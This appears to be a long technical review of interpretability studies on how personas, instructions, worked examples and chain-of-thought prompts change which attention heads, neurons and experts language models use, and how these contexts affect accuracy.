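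They also translated the persona instruction into seven other languages, which gives a rough baseline for how much paraphrasing affects accuracy. Llama3-8B scored 61.1 per cent on MMLU with no persona, 61.8 with the English instruction, 59.4 with the French, 54.8 with the Japanese and 33.3 with the Khmer. Translation is a harsher change than rewording in English, especially into a language the model may have seen little of. Even so, the gap between English and French was more than three times the gap between an English persona and none.

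## Do instructions, examples and reasoning prompts engage different parts of the model?

Instructions and worked examples specify the task, whereas a persona specifies who should answer. To get Ireland's capital, we can write the instruction "Map each country to its capital city. Ireland:". We can also give only examples, "Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Ireland:", from which the model has to infer the pattern. The two prompts share little except the final "Ireland:", but the correct continuation of both is "Dublin". To produce it, the model has to identify the task as naming capitals and retrieve the capital of Ireland. It could use different components for the first step, depending on the prompt, and the same components for the second.

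### How to build a function vector

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions and examples using function vectors. Adding a function vector to a model's residual stream makes the model perform a particular task. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for prompts with worked examples.

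The first step is to collect $N$ such prompts that the model answers correctly, record the output of every attention head at the last token, and average each head's output over the prompts:

$$\bar{\mathbf{a}}_h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{a}_h(p_i)$$

The prompts are about different countries, so the average should preserve the task they have in common and lose most of what is specific to Dublin or Cairo.

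The next step is to make the prompts uninformative by shuffling the answers, as in "Japan: Paris; Chile: Tokyo; France: Santiago; Ireland:". In a run on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, the researchers replace the output of a single head with its average from the good prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(\text{Dublin} \mid \tilde{p},\ \mathbf{a}_h \leftarrow \bar{\mathbf{a}}_h) - P(\text{Dublin} \mid \tilde{p})$$

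The 20 heads with the highest scores across all tasks form the set $A$, and the function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{\mathbf{a}}_h$$

To test the vector, researchers add it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network while the model processes a prompt that doesn't specify the task, such as "Ireland:".

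An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of uninformative text instead: strings of unrelated tokens, excerpts from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They matched each text to the real instruction in length and in the probability the model assigned to it. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote the real instructions after seeing examples of the task, and the team used the five that worked best. They tested Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 50 tasks, such as giving antonyms, translating words and naming the company behind a product.

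### Mostly different heads

The method also worked for instructions. In the best models, adding an instruction's function vector raised accuracy on prompts without a task description from below 20 per cent to above 50. But the top 20 attention heads for instructions were mostly different from the top 20 for examples. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Four is still about ten times as many as expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

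The top heads for instructions changed little between short and long instructions, or between the three kinds of uninformative text. This is close to a paraphrase baseline and makes it unlikely that the low overlap with the top heads for examples is only noise. However, some of the difference between the two sets may come from the choice of uninformative prompts. A head scores well if it supplies what the uninformative prompt lacks, and this differed between examples and instructions. Shuffled examples still show a list of countries and capitals, whereas a Wikipedia excerpt shows neither the format nor the kind of answer required. Individual heads also had much smaller effects for instructions than for examples, which suggests that the effect of instructions is spread over more heads and that the top 20 account for less of it.

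Adding both function vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. For some models and tests, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention rather than from different information in the two vectors.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs on the other. Both mixtures did worse than the ordinary vectors, but accuracy usually dropped less when they selected the heads with instructions and recorded the outputs on examples. The heads that matter for instructions thus seem to play a minor role with examples too, while the heads that matter for examples are less useful with instructions. Vectors built from unrelated heads gave accuracy no higher than with no vector, so the result depends on which heads are used.

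After a model has learned to predict text, developers teach it to follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Function vectors from instructions worked much better after this stage, while those from examples worked with or without it. In OLMo-2-7B, instruction vectors improved after fine-tuning on sample answers and again after training on preferences between answers, but a final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Post-training did not change how many of the top 20 heads the two kinds of prompt shared. Before it, the instruction heads were on average several layers deeper than the example heads, and afterwards they were at about the same depth. In some models without post-training, an instruction vector from the post-trained version raised accuracy nearly as much as it did in that version. In the Llama-3.2 models, this had almost no effect or a slightly negative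 one.

All these results concern attention heads at the last token. They are evidence about how the model recognises the task, but they don't directly show which neurons supply "Dublin". Two different sets of heads could add a similar "capital" signal to the residual stream and so activate the same neurons in later layers. Davidson and colleagues also point out that the model may have a common representation of the task that function vectors don't capture.

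### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a candidate for such a common representation. They converted each attention head's output into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and looked for heads whose top tokens describe the task, which they call lexical task heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 gives "cities" and its Chinese equivalent both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". For a question about which company makes a product, the same head gives "companies". Instructions and examples shared 73 per cent of lexical task heads on average over 17 tasks.

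Davidson and colleagues tested the same model and found only 4 shared heads out of 20. The two results are compatible because the studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose the heads that did most to restore the right answer, averaged over all tasks, while Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, based on whether their output could be read as a description of that task. Their threshold was also lenient, since a head qualified if a word from a prepared list was among its top ten tokens in at least a tenth of the prompts.

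A head can be readable without affecting the model's answer, so Yang and colleagues tested the heads by activation patching. They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, multiplied the averages by a constant and copied them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the outputs came from instructions or from examples, but not when they came from a related task, such as naming a country's currency. Depending on the task, patching recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of normal performance. For some tasks, most of the mechanism must therefore be elsewhere in the model, perhaps partly in the heads that produce function vectors.

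The same heads may also help explain why some prompts work better than others. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving antonyms varied fourfold depending on the prompt. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, adding examples increased both accuracy and the number or strength of these heads. This correlation is weak evidence, since the examples could have increased each for separate reasons. Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence by taking prompts that had failed and replacing the heads' outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts, which corrected some of the answers.

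Sometimes a prompt fails because it suggests the wrong task. Given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea can count as either the missile's maker or its country. Such prompts activated the maker-naming heads less and the country-naming heads more.

Yang and colleagues also studied the recall step and identified "retrieval heads", whose outputs correspond to the answer, such as "Tokyo". They report that instructions and examples share these heads too. Strengthening the lexical task heads caused more retrieval heads to produce the right answer and increased the retrieval heads' contribution to that answer's logit. These results support the view that both kinds of prompt use largely the same components to retrieve the answer but activate them to different degrees. The study did not examine which feed-forward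 neurons these heads draw on.

### Effects before the last token

Examples can also change how the model processes the rest of the input. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Geometry of Prompting* by having models sort sentences into five emotions. They measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the emotions using the residual stream, both averaged over the tokens of the sentence being sorted and at the last token of the prompt.

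At the sentence's tokens, examples made the categories clearly easier to separate in the early and middle layers, while an instruction had little effect. Examples helped about as much with shuffled labels or arbitrary letters as with the right labels. Even examples for a different task, such as sorting the sentences by topic, helped somewhat. Seeing similar sentences therefore seems to matter more than learning which label goes with which sentence. At the last token, both instructions and examples made the categories easier to separate, but examples helped more.

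With five or fewer examples, the model was less accurate than with an instruction, even though its internal representation separated the categories better. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10 per cent to about 60 per cent depending on which examples the prompt contained, while separability barely changed. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the failures arise mainly in the readout, the step that turns the last vector into a word. Comparing activations could therefore reveal a large difference between an instruction and a set of examples without showing why one gives worse answers.

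They also tested soft prompts, which put optimised vectors before the input instead of words. Soft prompts led to more accurate answers than examples did, but they acted mainly in the later layers and left the earlier processing of the sentence almost unchanged. So three ways of specifying the same task can all work while changing the model's activations in different places.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same stories with two different instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". This shows what happens when an instruction redirects the model, but it doesn't compare two contexts for one question, because the right answers differ. The relative difference between the model's internal vectors under the two instructions grew with depth in all the models tested, from at most 0.01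 in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then looked for a single rule $f$ that turns a story's vector under one instruction, $\mathbf{h}_A$, into its vector under the other, $\mathbf{h}_B$. The simplest rule adds the same vector to every story:

$$f(\mathbf{h}_A) = \mathbf{h}_A + \mathbf{b}$$

This shift explained the largest share of the change on stories that the researchers had not used to fit the rule. But it leaves all distances between stories the same, so it can't move the sad stories closer together. For that, the rule also needs a matrix that mixes the dimensions:

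$$f(\mathbf{h}_A) = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{h}_A + \mathbf{b}$$

Rules of this kind nearly reproduced the arrangement of stories under the second instruction. When the researchers put the transformed vectors into a run with the first instruction, a simple shift made the model's answers more relevant to the second, and more flexible rules improved them further. Adding a function vector is also a simple shift, which may be one reason it recovers only part of a prompt's effect. The fitted rules still mostly worked when the researchers reworded the second instruction, so they don't just reflect its exact wording.

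### Neurons tied to instructions

There is less evidence about individual neurons. In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 instructions of six types, including code, mathematics and summarisation. For each instruction, they selected the neurons that were active on the highest proportion of its tokens. Two instructions of the same type generally shared more of these neurons than two of different types. In three series of LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, the selected neurons were common in the early and late layers and much rarer in the middle.

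But instructions of one type also share words, such as "function" and "list" in programming, so these neurons may respond to the wording and have no role in carrying out the instruction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues argue against this because vocabulary varies a lot within each type, but they did not measure text similarity, and their method doesn't switch any neurons off. They also compared the neurons selected for the same instruction before and after fine-tuning, and found an overlap of 0.38 to 0.62, depending on the model and the type of instruction. So the neurons' response to the same text partly changes with training.

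Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried to find where a model stores its ability to follow instructions. They noted that a component can look important in activation patching just because it passes on a signal from an earlier one. They therefore copied weights instead of activations, moving one component at a time from a model trained to follow instructions into its base version, while the prompt stayed the same. To judge the result, they computed a direction in the residual stream, the average difference between prompts with and without an instruction. If $F$ measures how closely the model's vector aligns with this direction, a component's score is the share of the gap between the two models that it closes:

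$$\frac{F(\text{base with the component replaced}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

The results suggest that early-layer components carry the first signals of an instruction, middle-layer attention heads combine and route them, and later components turn them into a response. Sun and colleagues could not replace every neuron separately, so they screened neurons with a gradient-based estimate. The score also measures whether an internal direction returns, which could happen without the model following the instruction any better.

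Removal experiments show that different tasks can depend on different neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, removing the neurons most selective for some language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. The models then made grammatical errors but could largely still reason, whereas removing the neurons for physical reasoning made them draw wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. But this experiment compared different tasks. The equivalent test for instructions and examples would be to select neurons using one kind of prompt, remove them, and ask the same questions with the other kind.

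### Reasoning prompts

A chain-of-thought prompt contains worked examples that spell out the steps before the answer, and the model usually then writes out its own steps. Yang, Zhao and Li (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, compared such prompts with standard ones, whose examples give only the answer. They tested three Gemma 2 models and LLaMA2-13B on 50 questions from each of nine datasets covering arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation. For each feed-forward block, they measured the share of neurons with an activation above zero and the average activation of those neurons. With chain-of-thought prompts, more neurons were active in the final layers, but their average activation was lower. They interpret this as a sign of "more extensive knowledge retrieval".

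The rise in the share of active neurons and the fall in their average activation may be a single effect. Suppose that four neurons have activations of 2, 2, −0.1 and −0.1 with a standard prompt, and 2, 2, 0.1 and 0.1 with a chain-of-thought prompt. The share of active neurons doubles from 50 to 100 per cent, and their average activation falls from 2 to 1.05, although the two strong neurons are unchanged and the two weak ones have each risen by only 0.2. The count also excludes negative activations, which matter in the gated blocks of these models.

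The two prompts also produce different text. A standard prompt often produces a fixed phrase such as "The answer is 39", while a chain-of-thought prompt produces whole sentences that could continue in many ways. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model gave the tokens it wrote an average probability of about 0.95 with standard prompts and 0.85 with chain-of-thought prompts. Chain-of-thought prompts may activate more neurons in the final layers simply because more words are plausible. The study did not remove any neurons to check whether the additional ones contributed to the answers.

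The same lead researchers then ran a larger study, *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), with six models of up to 70 billion parameters and the full test sets. Chain-of-thought prompts generally reduced the number of active neurons across the whole network. In LLaMA3.1-70B, the number fell from about 820,000 to 790,000 on a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. In the final layers, the prompts reduced the number of active neurons on tasks with open answers, such as GSM8K, but increased it on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

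The larger study suggests that chain-of-thought prompts focus the model's processing on open tasks and help it compare the options on closed ones. So a higher count can mean broader retrieval or more thorough comparison, while a lower count can mean better focus. Since either a rise or a fall can explain better answers, we can't tell from the count alone what the neurons are doing. The researchers acknowledge that they have found only correlations.

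Averaging over all the words the model writes also makes it hard to see where retrieval takes place. One question is whether Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins lived longer. A model that answers at once has to compare the two lifespans before it writes a name. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it can first write that Haecker died at 65 and Watkins at 69, then read both numbers from its own text. It might retrieve the same facts in both cases but at different tokens, and the average would also include many words that require no retrieval. A better comparison would look at the neurons active just before the model writes "65" and test whether removing them also prevents the model from answering correctly without written steps.

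## Can the model answer with only the neurons that one context selects?

To test whether a model needs certain neurons, researchers can keep those most active under a prompt, delete the rest, and see whether the model still answers. Engineers have run many versions of this test because a model runs faster when it computes only part of its network. Their results indicate how few neurons an answer requires and how much the prompt changes which ones are required.

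### From one token to a whole answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, ran each input twice through OPT models with 30 to 175 billion parameters. They recorded which attention heads and neurons had the largest outputs in the first run, then used only those in the second. The predictions stayed similar even when the second run left out up to 80 per cent of the heads and 95 per cent of the neurons at a given token. Different examples used different sets of heads and neurons, which they called contextual sparsity. To predict these sets accurately, they needed a vector that already contained information from the surrounding text, because the token alone was a poor guide.

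Fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons in OPT-175B have a nonzero output at any one token, and deleting a neuron that outputs zero changes nothing, so the figure of 95 per cent is less surprising than it looks. Neurons in gated blocks rarely output exactly zero, so deleting them usually changes the block's output.

Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, tested several gated models, and kept the same neurons for the whole answer. They had noticed that a neuron with a relatively high activation at one token of a text tends to have one at the other tokens too. Their score for neuron $k$ divides its activation at each prompt token by the length of the list $\mathbf{a}(t)$ of all activations in that layer, then combines the tokens:

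$$s_k = \sqrt{\sum_t \left(\frac{a_k(t)}{\|\mathbf{a}(t)\|}\right)^2}$$

The model then writes its answer with the top-scoring half of the neurons in each layer. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, along with a control that keeps a fixed half of the neurons, chosen by the size of their weights.

| Task | All neurons | Half, chosen from the prompt | Half, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sentence's ending (HellaSwag) | 57.2 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
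| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 77.7 | 73.2 | 66.5 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 77.4 | 77.2 | 56.6 |
| Summarising news (XSum) | 27.2 | 24.8 | 9.7 |

The HellaSwag results don't show which neurons matter, because the fixed half does just as well. On the other tasks, the choice of neurons clearly affects performance. However, the full model always processed the prompt, and in the two multiple-choice tests only the last token went through the reduced network. For a question about Ireland's capital, the early layers could therefore add Ireland's attributes with every neuron available. The experiment tests which neurons the model needs to finish an answer, but provides little evidence about the earlier steps of recall.

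Harder tasks need more of the network. *Sirius* (2024) found that contextual sparsity worked well for summarising and for questions about a given text but failed at reasoning. With half of the network removed, Llama-3-70B-Instruct did worse on school mathematics problems than the intact 8B model. In the ideal case, correcting 11 per cent of the tokens would have restored its full performance, so a set of neurons can be enough for most of an answer and still fail at the few tokens that determine whether it is right.

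### How much of the selection comes from the prompt?

Dong and colleagues found little overlap between the top neurons for different Wikipedia passages in most layers, unless they selected a large share of all neurons. *GLASS* (2025) measured overlap between sets that each contained half the neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the half selected from the prompt had an overlap of 0.527 with the half that was most active while the model wrote its answer. A ranking that ignored the prompt did almost as well, at 0.510, and combining the two rankings gave 0.604. Two random halves would have an overlap of about 0.333. Many of the neurons that a prompt selects would therefore be active under other prompts too.

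Later methods try to separate the two parts. *SelectInfer* (2026) distinguishes task-specific neurons from model-specific ones, and *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) updates its selection as the model answers, because important neurons periodically become active again. Even the general-purpose units are not always active. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) reports that even when a method skips only 10 per cent of units for each input, it is hard to find units that it never skips.

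In *Task-Aware Spectral Pruning*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made one selection, or mask, for each of five kinds of task. They removed attention heads and groups of 1,024 neurons from Llama-3-70B after predicting how much each removal would harm the task. The mask applied both while the model read the prompt and while it answered. With 43 per cent less computation, the model kept 97.7 per cent of its original score on average, against 93.3 per cent with one mask shared by all tasks and 85.6 per cent with random masks. Tailoring the mask to the task added little for factual recall. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the score fell from 68.4 to 67.2 with task masks and to 65.9 with the shared mask.

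The masks for reasoning and code had an overlap of 0.78, those for factual questions and translation 0.52, and those for reasoning and open-ended writing 0.24. Shihab and colleagues also varied the mask within each task and found 10 to 18 versions that scored within half a point of each other. These versions overlapped by 0.78 to 0.84, so the reasoning and code masks differed about as much as two versions of the mask for a single task. The masks for reasoning and open-ended writing differed much more. Their overlap was even lower than the 0.40 or so expected from two random masks, assuming that masks which keep 57 per cent of the computation also keep 57 per cent of the units. *CASS* (2026) also found little overlap between tasks in many layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct when it selected the top 20 per cent of neurons.

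### A subnetwork for each persona

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* applies the same idea to personas, but removes individual weights instead of whole neurons. The procedure starts with calibration data, usually 128 short texts written in the style of a persona. For the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \text{average of } |h_j|$$

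where $h_j$ is the value of input $j$ on the calibration texts. For each output, the mask keeps the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 40 per cent. A variant of the method refines this ranking with the variance of the inputs. The model then runs with the mask and no persona prompt.

In Llama-2-13B, the masks for opposite personality types differed by only 0.75 to 1.34 per cent on average. We would expect small differences, since the size of each weight is the same for every persona and only the activations differ. Yet the paper reports an overlap of 0.40 between the masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and 0.24 with the variant. Two random masks that each keep 40 per cent of the weights would overlap by 0.25. The reported overlaps are hard to reconcile with differences of about 1 per cent, unless the settings or definitions changed. A third type of mask, for opposite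 personas, is built by assigning competing weights to one persona or the other, so the low overlap between these masks is not evidence that the model itself separates the personas.

The masks changed behaviour. On a test of power-seeking answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57 to 60.5 per cent with the masks, compared with 45.5 per cent with a persona prompt and 69.5 per cent after fine-tuning. With 60 per cent of its weights removed, Llama-2-13B switched to the intended personality type 43.75 per cent of the time with the simple score and 75 per cent with the variant. The paper also reports large gains over prompting in role-play, but its prompting scores for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places on all five scripts. This looks like an error, so the size of those gains is uncertain.

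Llama-3-8B's general ability fell slightly, from 37.8 to between 36.2 and 36.9 per cent on MMLU and from 67.5 to between 65.3 and 66.8 per cent on HellaSwag. The paper puts the loss at no more than 1.6 per cent, but the largest fall on HellaSwag is 2.2 points. The starting MMLU score is also very low for this model. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the test had little room to show a loss of knowledge.

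These results don't show which weights the model uses when a prompt gives it a persona. In one experiment, deleting weights with the mask for an introverted, feeling type (INFP) changed how Llama-3-8B answered a personality questionnaire. Restoring the deleted weights in part of layer 3 moved the answers back towards the model's usual type, so part of the persona came from deleting those weights. A prompt deletes no weights, so a model with a persona prompt must produce the persona at least partly in another way.

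### Models that choose their own neurons

In a mixture-of-experts model, the selection is part of the design. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, describe the standard form. The router multiplies the token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix $\mathbf{R}$ to give each expert a score, and the layer uses only the set $E$ of experts with the highest scores:

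$$\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{R}\mathbf{h}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{e \in E} s_e \, \text{FF}_e(\mathbf{h})$$

The weights $s_e$ come from the scores. The neurons in all other experts contribute exactly nothing, so researchers don't need a threshold to decide which experts the model used. Since $\mathbf{R}$ is fixed, a context can change the choice of experts only by changing $\mathbf{h}$. Similar vectors get similar scores, but very different vectors can also get the same experts.

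Context changes which experts a model selects for identical words. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into everyday and coding contexts, and a six-token sentence into everyday and medical contexts. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the experts selected in the different contexts overlapped strongly in the first layer and less in later layers, where the vectors contain more information about the context. In a single example from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the experts selected for "bank" in a river context and a financial context overlapped by only 14 to 33 per cent.

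Such examples change the meaning of the word as well as the text around it. *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. The surrounding text differed in both groups. The paper rescaled the overlap in experts so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, to allow comparison between models with different numbers of experts.

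The overlap was lower when the sense differed, both in DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of 256 experts, and in two Mixtral models, which use 2 of 8. The gap was wider in the middle layers and in larger models. So routing responds to meaning, not just to changes in the neighbouring words.

A persona or an instruction about style usually doesn't change what the question's words mean. Wang and colleagues gave another model, Ling-mini, pairs of requests, including one pair that asked it to explain the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts while reading both prompts in a pair. Once it began to write, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others. But counts over a whole prompt can hide a change at a few important tokens, and the later differences may arise only because the answers used different words.

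### Sufficient is not the same as used

Suppose that without neurons A and B, the model would score Cork 1.0 higher than Dublin. When the prompt assigns a scientist persona, A raises Dublin's score relative to Cork's by 2.0 and B raises it by 1.9. With an artist persona, A adds 1.9 and B adds 2.0. If we keep only the stronger neuron for each persona, we keep A for the scientist and B for the artist, and the model still answers "Dublin" both times, with a lead of 1.0. The two selections don't overlap, and each is sufficient for the answer. But the full model uses both neurons under both personas, in almost the same proportions.

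Real models also contain alternative sets of neurons that can each change an answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the intermediate step usually made three small models prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the answer changed, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Being sufficient to change an answer is not quite the same as being sufficient to produce one, but the problem of choosing between subsets is the same.

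Setting neurons to zero can also make them look more relevant to a question than they are. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that, when set to zero, cut the right answer's lead on capital-city questions by 27 per cent. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, the lead hardly changed. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about the particular country. A sufficient set found by zeroing all other neurons would have to include neurons like these.

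Similar results exist for circuits, which are sets of connections between components. In small test networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced the same behaviour without error. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that let Pythia models copy a sequence of tokens. The circuits differed between rare and common tokens, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped copy common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

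Their method can detect real differences. They trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from memory, depending on a cue, and the circuits for the two tasks differed in function as well as structure. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two sets can replace each other.

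### Swapping the neurons between contexts

The decisive test is to answer under context A with the neurons selected under context B. If $\text{acc}(A, S_B)$ is the accuracy under A with only B's neurons, the cost of the swap is

$$\text{acc}(A, S_A) - \text{acc}(A, S_B)$$

The test needs several controls. The sets must be small enough that random sets of the same size fail, and $S_B$ must work under B, since otherwise it may just be a bad selection. The reduction should apply from the first token, so that the full model can't contribute to the answer. The test also needs a paraphrase baseline, such as a swap between two wordings of "scientist". *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that even equivalent examples can lead to substantially different circuits.

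Some experiments have selected parts of a model using one text and tested them on others. Dong and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarise articles with neurons selected using a different article and its summary, which appeared in every prompt as an example. The summaries scored 21.1 for word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 24.8 when the neurons were selected using the whole prompt and 27.2 for the full model. Selecting neurons using the entire dataset gave 23.3, so part of the loss probably came from relying on a single example. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, selected using one handwritten paragraph. This barely affected the model's predictions on prompts about four other topics but made its predictions of the answers considerably worse.

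Shihab and colleagues swapped masks between tasks. When 30 per cent of prompts got the wrong mask, the model kept an average of 95.2 per cent of its original score, down from 98.7 per cent. This implies a drop of about 12 points on the prompts with the wrong mask, to close to the level of a random mask. In conversations that alternated between factual questions and reasoning, the model scored 69.6 when it kept the factual mask throughout and 71.9 when the mask changed with the task, while the full model scored 72.8. Factual recall and reasoning therefore seem to need partly different components, but these experiments compared different tasks and didn't test the same question in two contexts.

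*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) kept the task more similar and varied the scenario, for example from a purchase to hiring someone for a service. The neurons linked to biased answers in one scenario included only about 12 to 16 per cent of those found in another, and removing them reduced bias less the more the scenarios differed. However, the study deleted the neurons selected in another scenario rather than keeping only those neurons, and it measured bias, which has no right answer like "Dublin".

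None of these experiments swaps the neurons selected under two personas while keeping a factual question fixed. Elhelo and colleagues ran the closest test on facts, but they compared question formats instead of personas and used masks trained to be specific to one format.

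## Do larger internal shifts go with larger changes in accuracy?

If prompt contexts change accuracy by changing which neurons the model uses, then contexts that cause larger shifts in neuron use should generally cause larger changes in accuracy. Testing this requires measuring both the internal shift and the change in accuracy for each context. Accuracy is harder to measure than it looks, and studies have reached different conclusions about whether persona prompts raise accuracy, lower it or have no effect.

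### How much personas change accuracy

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested models from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions with each of 162 roles, including lawyer, mother and AI assistant. No role significantly improved accuracy over the question alone, and some lowered it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, no role significantly changed accuracy. Choosing the best role for each question would have raised accuracy significantly, but the paper's methods for predicting that role often did no better than choosing at random.

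This potential gain doesn't show that each question has a role that suits it. If a model had only a 5 per cent chance of answering a question correctly under each role, independently of the others, it would still answer correctly under at least one of the 162 roles 99.98 per cent of the time.

Personas seem to have more effect than rewording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in seven models. For every model and dataset, the results varied more between personas than between paraphrases. But some datasets covered beliefs and values, where we would expect a persona to matter.

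In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. They improved performance on at most 37 per cent of the tasks. This was with Llama-3.1-70B and fairly specialised experts, such as an expert in ancient history for a question on that subject.

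Irrelevant details often lowered accuracy. The team gave the models one of 12 names or six favourite colours, with sentences such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". The worst name or colour significantly lowered accuracy in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Picking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the problem. If each name had a 2.5 per cent chance of a falsely significant loss, and the names were independent, at least one would show such a loss in 26 per cent of tasks. But a regression over all models and tasks, which doesn't pick the worst case, also showed a significant average loss for names and colours. Larger models were no more robust to these details than smaller ones.

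Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report the clearest harm from expert personas. Accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent with a persona of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3 per cent with a description of about 150 tokens. With 14,042 questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these drops. Hu and colleagues counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model could not refuse or answer in the wrong format.

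The loss varied widely between models. In the table, "no persona" means the model keeps its default system prompt, if it has one, and "matched persona" means the persona the team assigned to each group of subjects.

| Model | No persona | Empty system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | – | 58.4 | 58.4 |
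| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

The results by subject raise doubts about the explanation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.3 per cent in science and 63.6 per cent in the humanities, whether it was given an expert persona or none. Its whole loss came from the social sciences and a group of other subjects, for which Hu and colleagues used a "helpful assistant" persona instead of an expert. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that expert personas did worse in all four groups.

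With the same helpful-assistant text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.0 per cent in the other subjects but 21.8 per cent in the social sciences, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A loss of factual knowledge would push the score towards 25 per cent, not below it. A model that always picked the same letter could score about 22 per cent, so the prompt may have affected how the model chose a letter, or the evaluation may contain an error. Ranking the four answer letters may also be a poor measure of the model's knowledge if all four were improbable because it would have started its answer with a word.

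Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona activates an instruction-following mode at the expense of recall, but they did not examine the models' internal activity. Long personas reduce accuracy more than short ones, and several measures of internal distance also grow with prompt length. A study comparing internal distance with accuracy could therefore find that distance and loss of accuracy rise together just because both depend on length.

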